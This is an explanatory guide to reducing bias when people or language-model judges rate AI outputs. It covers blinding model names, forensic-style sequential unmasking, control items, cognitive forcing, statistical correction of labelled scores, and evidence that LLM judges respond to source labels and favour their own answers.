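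Reviewers should guess the sources of the answers only after they have rated all of them. A reviewer who guesses after each rating will expect to be asked again and may start looking for clues in the next answer.

A small test can miss a substantial leak. With 100 outputs from each of two models and one guess per output, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Finding no significant difference would not prove that the blinding worked, but it would be enough if a leak of 14 percentage points were too small to matter. If the label effect were 0.2 points, a leak of that size would leave a bias of about 0.03 points.

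### What to do if reviewers can tell

Reviewers' reasons for their guesses often suggest a remedy. If they mention bullet points, the organiser can change the layout and repeat the review with new reviewers, since the original ones have already learned what to look for. If they mention tone or phrasing, rewriting every answer would remove the clue, but it could also add errors or correct existing ones.

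The organiser can also ask reviewers narrower questions. For example, reviewers can look up whether a drug causes drowsiness, so their beliefs about the author are less likely to affect their judgement than if they were asked "How good is this answer?"

If the source is still obvious, swapping the labels on some of the outputs can help estimate how much knowing the source changes scores. If labels move scores by 0.2 points and one model leads by 0.8, the lead is much too large for recognition to explain. If it leads by 0.1, the results don't show which model is better, and the organiser should report that along with reviewers' guesses about the source.

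Dropping every output that reviewers identified correctly would be a mistake. In the radiotherapy study, this would leave only 14 of the model's 50 answers, those that looked as if a person had written them. These may well differ in quality from the rest, so comparing them with the remaining expert answers would distort the results in a new way.

### Revealing context in stages

Some context cannot stay hidden because reviewers need it, but *Biased and Biasing* points out that even necessary information can bias them. A fingerprint examiner, for example, has to look at the suspect's print eventually. If they look at it first, they may then think they see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene.

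Forensic scientists have tried to solve this by controlling the order in which examiners see things. A 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed the idea for DNA evidence, and Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a general version called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far the examiner may later revise the first analysis and requires them to document any changes.

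The expanded version, known as LSU-E, applies to any kind of expert decision. It orders information by three criteria: how strongly it pushes towards a particular conclusion, how open it is to interpretation, and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. Examiners see information with low ratings first. Information with high ratings comes later or not at all, and a laboratory can set a cut-off above which it never reaches the examiner. These are some of the ratings they suggest for fingerprint work:

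| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings from a computer search for similar prints | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings draw on published experiments, but they are judgements, not measurements, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

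Computer rankings of candidate prints closely resemble the automatic scores that often accompany AI outputs. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The main analyst then compares the prints and records a decision before seeing the rankings. If the rankings change that decision, the analyst has to explain why. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* gives good reason to hold such scores back at first. In its experiment, people judged two faces to be more alike when they saw a high similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

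For AI outputs, a sensible order would usually be:

| Information | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the system's instructions | From the start |
| A reference answer | After recording a first judgement |
| An automatic checker's result | After the reference answer, if at all |
| Another reviewer's verdict | Only after the reviewer's own verdict is final |
| The model's name and the developer's claims | After all verdicts are final |

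At each stage the reviewer records a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. The software should lock each entry and log any later change as a new entry.

Asking reviewers to rate their confidence is worth the few extra seconds it takes. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, recommend confidence ratings as an alternative to letting firearms examiners answer "inconclusive". In a 2023 test, examiners gave that answer for almost half of the difficult comparisons, which left it unclear what they had seen. If a reviewer chooses "probably wrong" instead of "can't tell", analysts can use the answer to estimate how well reviewers distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Confidence ratings would also show when context makes reviewers more confident without changing their verdicts.

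The log matters because reviewers may still abandon a correct first judgement when they see wrong advice, as the radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study often did. An analyst who has both verdicts can use whichever suits the purpose. Suppose a reviewer changes 30 verdicts after seeing the reference answers, citing a specific error in 24 cases and saying only that the answer "doesn't match" in the other six. Those six are worth checking again, because the reference answer might be wrong or the model might have given a different correct answer.

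The argument for staged disclosure is stronger than the direct evidence that it works. A judgement recorded before the reviewer sees the context can't be influenced by it, but this doesn't show that the whole procedure reduces errors. Quigley-McBride and colleagues did not test whether their worksheet reduces errors, and they note that few laboratories have published accounts of using the method.

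### What reviewers need to know

Hiding too much also causes errors. Suppose a company has instructed its chatbot to answer in under 50 words and never to recommend a specific medicine. A reviewer who doesn't see these instructions may fail a correct answer for being short and evasive. A reviewer who doesn't see the user's request can't tell whether the answer addresses it. The instructions and the request are relevant to almost any question about quality, so reviewers should see both from the start.

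When to show a reference answer depends on whether the reviewer can work out the problem alone. A reviewer who reads the reference first may mark an answer wrong because it uses a different method, or pass faulty working because the final number matches. Reviewers who can work out the problem avoid this by judging the answer first. If they can't, their first judgement will be little better than a guess, and showing the reference from the start saves time. A reviewer checking the date of an obscure treaty, for example, gains nothing from guessing first.

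Editing outputs to hide their source can also change what reviewers are supposed to judge. A chatbot that writes "I am an AI and can't examine you" has identified itself, but it has also given the user a useful warning. Deleting the whole sentence would make the answer less careful. A neutral version, such as "I can't examine you", keeps the warning. Whoever makes these edits should keep the original text and apply the same rules to every source.

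Blind reviewers also can't use what they know about a model's typical faults. A reviewer who knows that a particular model often invents references will check them, but may not if the model's name is hidden. The physicians who were as satisfied with o1 as with OpenEvidence show how easily people overlook invented references. Having reviewers check the references in every output solves this. It takes longer, but it also catches references invented by models with a good reputation.

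Forensic laboratories often put a separate person, called a case manager or context manager, in charge of context. This person sees everything, decides what is relevant and passes it on at the right time. They can also check for mix-ups, such as an answer attached to the wrong request. But the context manager can also introduce bias. If they believe one model is better, they may edit its answers more carefully or choose easier control items for it, so written rules should settle as many of these decisions as possible beforehand.

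### Blind second reviews and control items

A second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's verdict if the second review is meant to give independent confirmation. Scurich and Albright describe the only study of second reviews in firearms examination, which used real cases in Europe. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times as high when the second did not know the first's conclusion. For example, if examiners who knew it disagreed in 5% of cases, those who did not would have disagreed in about 21%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which suggests that deference was part of the cause.

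Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study doesn't show whether blind checks caught more errors. Some of the additional disagreements were probably mistakes by the second examiner. Blind review still reveals doubtful cases, which someone can then re-examine. When the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, the check may hide a serious error. In a case at a Rhode Island crime laboratory, three examiners concluded that the same gun had fired two cartridge cases. Scientific American reports that visible differences should have ruled this out immediately, and that non-blind checking had made the original mistake worse.

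The experimental evidence is stronger for a related method, the evidence line-up. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with several prints, including some known not to match, without knowing which one is the suspect's. Quigley-McBride's *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020) reports an experiment in which line-ups neutralised the effect of context on people with no fingerprint training. A second experiment found that using line-ups only for the second examination would also be effective. Experts might respond differently. Line-ups also seem to make examiners more reluctant to declare a match, so they may miss some true matches.

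A review of AI outputs can include control items, which are answers that the organiser already knows to be right or wrong. They measure accuracy under the conditions of the actual review, but they do not remove bias. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018) describes a similar test, in which examiners handled fake cases under casework conditions. The examiners reached 31 conclusions about cartridge cases from the same gun and 22 about cartridge cases from different guns, and none of the 53 was misleading. That is reassuring, but with only 22 conclusions about different guns, the 95% interval for the rate of false matches still extends to about 15%.

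Control items have to include both right and wrong answers, in proportions that reviewers can't guess. In the 2023 firearms test, none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun in question. On the three difficult comparisons, examiners still declared a match 19% of the time, and some later said they had assumed there had to be one. Similarly, a reviewer who expects every batch to contain errors will probably mark some correct answers as wrong.

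The organiser also has to decide how to score the controls before anyone sees the results. The company that ran the 2023 test accepted "inconclusive" as a correct answer because it was the most common one, even though the bullets came from another gun. Every reviewer should also get the same control items. Each firearms examiner received a different set of fired bullets, and some sets had much clearer marks than others, so it was hard to tell a weak examiner from a difficult set. Organisers of AI reviews can easily avoid this problem because they can copy text exactly.

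### A protocol for 200 outputs

Suppose an organisation wants to know which of two models gives acceptable answers more often. It has 100 requests with reference answers, and each model has answered all of them, giving 200 outputs. It also has a context manager, four reviewers, an adjudicator and an analyst.

The context manager removes names, applies a common layout, gives every output a random code and keeps the key. Each reviewer gets 50 outputs, 25 from each model, and never sees two answers to the same request. This prevents reviewers from using the first answer as a reference when they judge the second. The manager also adds ten control items, five sound and five with a known error. These are the same two models' answers to other requests, so reviewers can't recognise them by their style.

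| Stage | Who | What they see | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Context manager | Everything | 0 |
| 2. First judgement | Four reviewers, each with 50 outputs and the 10 controls | Request, system's instructions and output | 240 |
| 3. Reference check | The same reviewers | The reference answer as well | 0 |
| 4. Blind second review | A different reviewer, for 50 outputs chosen at random, 25 per model | The same as in stages 2 and 3, without the first verdict | 50 |
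| 5. Adjudication | Adjudicator, for disagreements | Request, instructions, output and reference, then both reviewers' unsigned reasons | About 10 |
| 6. Source guesses | Four reviewers | The two models' names and the outputs from stage 2 | 0 |
| 7. Analysis | Analyst | Verdicts for "X" and "Y", with the real names only after the analysis is finished | 0 |

In stage 2, reviewers record a pass or fail, their confidence from 1 to 6, and a reason. In stage 3 they can change the verdict, but the first one stays in the log. The adjudicator also records a judgement before reading the two reviewers' reasons. The estimate of ten adjudications is based on the assumption that reviewers disagree about one output in five.

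The protocol needs about 300 full reviews instead of 200. Of the extra 100, 40 are for control items, 50 for second reviews and 10 for adjudication. If a full review takes six minutes, a look at the reference answer one minute and a guess ten seconds, the work takes about 35 hours. A simple review, in which one person marks each output with the reference answer in view, takes 20 hours. The context manager's preparation would probably take another day or two.

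The control items can reveal a reviewer who passes everything, but they cannot measure anyone's accuracy precisely. If reviewers caught 80% of the known errors, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points for all four reviewers combined, and much wider for each one. Giving every output a second review would check individual verdicts better. That would add 150 second reviews and about 30 adjudications, bringing the total to roughly 480.

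An organisation could use the 100 extra reviews to cover 50 more requests instead. With pass rates of about 80%, increasing the sample from 100 to 150 outputs per model would reduce the margin of error on the difference between the models from roughly 11 percentage points to about 9. But a larger sample would not reduce bias. If knowing a model's name had as much effect as the AI label has on ratings of creative writing, it could lower a pass rate from 80% to about 73%. Hiding the names requires no extra reviews, so an organisation with little money should keep that step and reduce the number of second reviews first.

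## Can reviewers who have seen the context correct for it?

Organisers can't always hide context. People who rate a chatbot inside its own app know which product they are using, and annotators who start from a model's labels to save time have to see those labels. Sometimes organisers realise that context may have affected the reviewers only after the reviews are finished. In such cases, organisers can try to change how reviewers use what they know, or correct the scores afterwards.

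A remedy may help reviewers reject wrong advice while still accepting the rest. It may also just make them reject more advice of every kind, which improves their accuracy only if the advice is often wrong. Researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is a sentence warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes, in the hope that they will check its advice more carefully. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings. Participants played clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong about ten, all of which had a narrow 60–40 split between the two colours.

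In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the images the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Warned of errors | Told "80% correct" | No warning | No AI |
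|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 13% | 20% | 29% | – |
| 2 | 198 | 17% | – | 30% | – |
| 3 | 243 | 32% | – | 35% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, which repeated the second, the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. If the warning has the same effect in both experiments, combining their results gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. The warning probably helps a little, but in the third experiment, people who received it still made eight times as many mistakes on these images as people who worked alone.

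The warnings did not make people less accurate on images the AI classified correctly. This is only weak evidence that people rejected just the wrong advice, because they could classify nearly all of those images without the AI and would have lost little accuracy by ignoring it.

Participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. A reviewer who knows the error rate still doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) similarly argues that awareness of bias is not enough for mental health experts who assess people for the courts, and that they need structured procedures.

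Most of the evidence on training comes from other kinds of judgement. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and how to avoid them made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. But the researchers had designed the cases to test for specific cognitive errors, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary work. Another study in the review found that training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

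Training can also make people rely on advice more. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use such advice, describes training that reduced cognitive biases and led people to take more advice from others. Relying more on advice would help reviewers who reject good advice, but could harm those who already accept too much.

### Paying for accuracy

Reviewers may accept wrong suggestions because checking takes effort and brings no reward. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bonus would help. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They had prepared the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's suggestions. They scored only the last seven, of which four were wrong, so accepting them all would have scored 43%.

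Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It was worth only 7.5 pence per person on average, so a larger bonus might have more effect. But a bonus can't give participants knowledge they lack, and they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, compared with 82% of errors such as confused digits.

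A bonus for overall accuracy also gives reviewers little reason to check an AI that is usually right. If 95% of its suggestions are correct, a reviewer can score 95% by accepting them all. An organiser could instead pay reviewers for each planted error they find and deduct something for each correct suggestion they reject.

Beck and colleagues also made rejecting a suggestion more work for half of the participants, who had to enter the correct value each time. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so they made fewer unnecessary corrections but missed more errors. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw data (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the participants. A form that asks for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI would probably have the same effect.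 Asking for a reason with every verdict avoids this, but takes longer.

Another option is to choose reviewers who are sceptical of AI. In this experiment they were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also made more unnecessary corrections. But most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours reviewers who reject many of them. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, rejecting many could make a reviewer less accurate.

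### Making reviewers think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision and make people think about it. Medical examples include checklists and a pause before a final diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to advice from an AI. They argued that people form a general view of whether the AI is competent and rarely examine each recommendation.

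Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, and in one version also with a confidence level. Others used one of three forcing designs, which added a step before the same suggestion and explanation:

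- The participant had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- The participant had to answer first and could then change the answer.
- The participant had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Each person used two of the study's designs, one after the other. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The last row can be calculated from the first two, because the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals.

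| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. It recovered nearly half the accuracy that people had lost by seeing wrong advice. But it did not improve overall accuracy across the meals, possibly because people also made less use of good advice.

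The five-point loss when the AI was right could easily be due to chance. If the loss is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more reliable AI if missing its errors is much worse than rejecting some of its correct answers.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the time they add may be the best way to choose between them. A 30-second wait adds 100 minutes to a review of 200 outputs. Requiring reviewers to answer first takes as long as reviewing without the AI, plus the time to compare the two answers. A button adds almost no time, but it has little effect if reviewers always click it.

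Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), though they did not like or trust the system significantly less. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its review software based on reviewers' preferences might therefore choose a version that makes them miss more errors.

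Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people more if they enjoyed difficult thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The difference between those gains could be due to chance, and both groups became much better at identifying the right ingredient.

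### Has cognitive forcing worked elsewhere?

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. Perhaps a pause helps only when people can use it to work out the answer. People judging meals without AI could find the right ingredient half of the time, but few people can reliably predict whether a patient will become violent. This would also explain why answering before seeing the AI's answer gives incomplete protection in medicine, where Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists often gave up correct judgements after seeing wrong advice.

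Reviewers of long AI answers need a version of forcing that doesn't require writing a whole answer first. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 34 employees of a large company corrected a model's answers to questions about staff benefits. Some had to write their own answer first, some had to read the relevant company document before they saw the question, and some saw coloured highlights on the sentences in the document that most resembled the model's answer. With about 11 people per method, the experiment was too small to rank the three. But reading the document first is a practical option for factual reviews, because a careful reviewer has to read it anyway.

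The extra step also has to leave enough time to think. Beck and colleagues cite *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which gave people between 10 and 25 seconds for each AI-assisted decision, as evidence that people anchor more when time is short. A reviewer who earns a fixed amount per output has a reason to hurry through any forcing step.

### Looking for reasons against the first impression

People who have already formed an impression tend to notice evidence that supports it. The "consider the opposite" technique asks them to think of reasons why that impression might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two related prompts on people reviewing AI outputs.

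The 214 participants judged plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which also appeared in the draft. One group received an "assumptions" prompt to identify what the plan took for granted. A second group received a "what if" prompt to choose the most important step and think about what would happen if it changed or failed, which is closer to considering the opposite. A third group received both prompts and a fourth received neither.

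People with the assumptions prompt accepted faulty plans and drafts significantly less often than people with the "what if" prompt. But neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that either prompt is better than none. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound outputs, though the differences were not significant, so there is no sign that the prompt made people more likely to reject outputs in general.

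A second analysis of the same data doesn't settle whether the assumptions prompt helped, because its reported results conflict. It gives the odds of accurate feedback with this prompt as 0.45 times the odds with no prompt (*p* = 0.002), which would mean the prompt did harm. But it also ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the raw results, and shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, where their raw accuracy was lower. The likeliest explanation is that the analysis predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the prompt more than halved the odds of a mistake. However, Ghosh and colleagues also report that this analysis found no significant difference between the assumptions group and the group without a prompt.

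The prompts did not significantly increase the overall mental effort people reported, but someone has to write them for each output. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions about assumptions. This saves time, but a model that overlooked a problem in the plan may also leave it out of the questions. Participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce their acceptance of faulty outputs.

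A scoring rubric also limits the influence of a first impression, because it replaces one broad question with several specific ones. The evidence for this is indirect. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people found it easier to check an AI's data analysis when its goals and assumptions appeared as separate items they could edit. The emergency medicine review reports that a checklist improved medical students' decisions on practice cases, which did not involve AI.

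Rubric criteria, like other narrow questions, should work best when reviewers can check the answers. Asking people to judge objective quality and coherence did not clearly reduce the AI penalty in creative writing, perhaps because those words still left a lot to interpretation. A rubric also takes time to write and apply, and reviewers may overlook a serious fault that it doesn't mention.

### Explanations, confidence levels and several suggestions

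An explanation could help reviewers reject a wrong verdict by showing where the AI went wrong. But *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task.

Suppose an automatic checker marks a mathematical proof wrong. If its explanation is that the fourth line divides by zero, the reviewer can confirm or dismiss this in seconds. If its explanation is only that the reasoning is incomplete, the reviewer has to work through the whole proof to check, and may accept the verdict instead. The first explanation helps the reviewer whether the verdict is right or wrong, but the second may make a wrong verdict more convincing.

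The meal experiment does not show whether explanations help, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, but most of the explanation was about the carbohydrate content and flavour of possible replacements. People could notice these mistakes only by comparing the photograph with the list of ingredients the AI had recognised.

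Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with an AI. That average may combine explanations that are easy to check with others that are not. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists followed wrong advice less often after seeing heatmaps, which may be an example of explanations that are easy to check.

A confidence level can help reviewers decide what to check. Suppose a checker gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence, and these figures are accurate. The first group contains 40 errors and the second contains 80. A reviewer who rechecks only the 200 doubtful verdicts can find two-thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work of rechecking them all. But showing confidence levels would be useless if they were the same for right and wrong verdicts, and harmful if they were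 highest for the wrong ones.

In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence level to the explanation made no significant difference. The level appeared only when the AI was uncertain, and participants could not check its suggestion against a reliable source. A confidence display may be more useful to reviewers who have such a source.

Showing several suggestions instead of one should make reviewers compare them, but only if the suggestions differ in substance. The AI in the meal experiment offered four replacements each time, but when it had misidentified the main source of carbohydrates, all four were for the wrong ingredient. Verdicts from separate checkers are more likely to differ when one is wrong, but they cost more to produce and take longer to read. Checkers with similar weaknesses may also make the same mistake.

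### Correcting scores after the review

If reviewers can't avoid being influenced, an analyst may be able to measure the influence and remove it from the average. Suppose reviewers who know a model's name have rated 500 of its answers, with an average of 3.6 out of 5. Other reviewers then rate a random 100 of those answers blind. The blind ratings average 3.9, while the labelled ratings of the same 100 answers average 3.6, so the label seems to lower scores by 0.3 points. The analyst uses the blind ratings for those 100 answers and adds 0.3 to the labelled ratings of the other 400, which gives an average of 3.9 for all 500.

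Comparing blind reviewers with reviewers who saw the label isolates the label's effect only if the two groups are otherwise similar. If the blind reviewers happen to be more generous, the analyst will mistake their generosity for an effect of the label. Assigning reviewers at random prevents a systematic difference, but each group needs enough reviewers for unusually strict and generous people to balance out.

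The correction also adds uncertainty, because the 0.3 is an estimate from 100 answers. The table assumes ratings have a standard deviation of one point and ignores differences between reviewers. How much the correction helps depends on the correlation between labelled and blind ratings of the same answer.

| Ratings used | Average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labelled, uncorrected | 3.6 | 0.09, plus the bias |
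| 100 blind only | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| 500 labelled and 100 blind, correlation 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| 500 labelled and 100 blind, correlation 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| 500 blind | 3.9 | 0.09 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the corrected average is no more precise than the average of the 100 blind ratings alone. The 500 labelled ratings improve precision only when the correlation is higher. When it is lower, the correction makes the estimate less precise, and the analyst should use only the blind ratings.

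Even an accurate correction of the average can leave individual scores wrong. Suppose the label lowers scores by 0.5 points for the 300 answers that give advice and has no effect on the 200 that solve arithmetic problems. The average effect is 0.3 points. Adding 0.3 to every labelled score leaves the advice 0.2 points too low and the arithmetic 0.3 points too high, so a ranking would unfairly favour arithmetic. The analyst could correct each kind separately, but would have only about 60 blind ratings for advice and 40 for arithmetic. With a correlation of 0.5, the margins of error on those corrections would be about 0.25 and 0.31 points.

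An earlier verdict can distort individual ratings without changing their average. If a checker passes half of the answers, and its "pass" raises ratings by half a point while its "fail" lowers them by the same amount, the average effect is zero. The analyst would make no correction, although every rating is half a point too high or too low.

Nor can the correction restore a lost ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose 70% of the answers are good and 30% are bad, and that reviewers read less carefully when they know the model's name:

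| | Good answers | Bad answers | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Labelled | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Labelled, with 0.3 added | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The corrected average is right, but the gap between good and bad answers is still half what it was. Doubling the differences between scores would restore the average gap but also double the random variation in the ratings. If a reviewer missed an invented reference and gave the answer a high score, no adjustment to the scores will reveal the mistake, so someone has to read the answer again.

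Statistical correction is therefore most useful when an organisation needs only an average and already has many labelled ratings, or gets them from customers who know what product they are using. If it is still planning the review and can hide the labels from everyone, 500 blind ratings give a more precise result than 500 labelled ratings plus 100 blind ones, with less work for reviewers.

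## Does replacing human reviewers with language models remove the bias?

To avoid reviewer bias, some organisations use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. A model doesn't get tired or rush through a badly paid task, but in experiments LLM judges still respond to source labels and earlier scores, sometimes more strongly than people do. Many also favour their own answers, even when the answers are unlabelled.

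### The same passages, judged by models

Haverals and Martin showed 13 language models the same Queneau passages, with the same three sets of labels, that they had shown to people. They then ran a larger experiment in which 14 models each wrote versions of the 30 exercises and judged all the models' versions against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's passage.

| Condition | GPT-4's passages, 13 judges | 14 models' passages, 14 judges |
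|---|---|---|
| Blind | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| True labels | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped labels | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Label effect | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

The 34.3-point effect among the models is 2.5 times the 13.7 points Haverals and Martin found among people. Each model judged every pair three times per condition, and the published margin of error was calculated as if these repeats were independent. Even if the repeats added no information, the margin on the models' effect (*h* = 0.70) would be only about 0.14, so the models as a group were clearly more susceptible than people (*h* = 0.28). Effects for individual models ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model made only about 90 judgements per condition, which is too few to show that every one of them was more susceptible than people.

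The effect was about as large when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so the prestige of Queneau's name does not explain it. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned people's prejudice from training texts and from the human preferences used to train them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Some people were at least as susceptible as these judges, however. The crowdworkers in Zhu and colleagues' study, who compared summaries and other everyday texts, showed label effects of 32 to 37 points. Replacing human reviewers with a model could therefore increase or reduce bias, depending on the reviewers, the model and the task.

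### Why agreement ratings barely moved

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found much smaller effects of human and AI labels. They asked o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, which the same four models had written on 24 topics such as lockdowns and healthcare. Each model rated every statement without a source and under nine attributions.

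Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.34 to 0.85 percentage points for three of the judges and raised it by 0.60 points for o3-mini, compared with no label. Attributing it to "a person" also changed agreement by less than a point.

The task probably explains part of the contrast with the Queneau experiment. Many people think of machines as uncreative, so an AI label may seem informative about literary style, but it reveals little about whether a healthcare policy is sensible. The way judgements were measured also matters. Haverals and Martin's judges had to choose between two labelled passages, and a slight bias can reverse a close choice. Germani and Spitale's judges rated one statement at a time, and their average agreement was above 90% even without labels. Ratings that high have little room to rise but plenty to fall, so the difference in measurement can't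 be the whole explanation.

Adding a nationality to the label made a much larger difference. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 points overall. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle. It seems to have judged whether the opinion suited the speaker, which it had not been asked to judge. The small effects of the labels "a person" and "an LLM" therefore do not show that these models ignore sources.

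### Famous names and "your own" work

A model's name can also influence LLM judges, although the most direct evidence comes from a small experiment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts and voted for the best post on each topic. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's.

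The paper says that judges favoured posts they believed they had written, but Gemini's votes contradict this. Claude's reputation is a better explanation, since its name helped a post whichever model had written it. Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed by at most 12 points, much less than votes for the best post did. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the judges voted repeatedly on the same ten topics and the paper reports no significance tests.

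Reputation can't explain the results of Chae and colleagues, who labelled the work only as "your own selection" or "another language model". Each judge rated sets of 20 story ideas that a model had picked from a list of 200. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had really made the selection. Compared with unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points and the "another language model" label lowered them by 0.28, so most of the effect came from marking others down.

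The labels also affected judgements of full research proposals, but the direction depended on the question. The "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. Models also do not always favour work they are told is theirs. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of the four judges agreed slightly less with statements when told they had written them than when given no source.

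### How a judge can favour its own answers without a label

Hiding the source does not stop a model from preferring its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

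Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Since all the judges ranked the same answer, a model does not score highly just because it writes good answers.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The smallest gap was 0.32 places and the largest, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 2.94. The published figures imply that Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. A developer who used only Sol as a judge would get a very different ranking from one who used the other seven.

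A language model acting as judge can favour its own answer without recognising it. For example, a model that wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy will say so when asked, then mark that answer correct when it acts as judge. The same could happen with style if a model writes long answers or detailed lists and also rates them highly.

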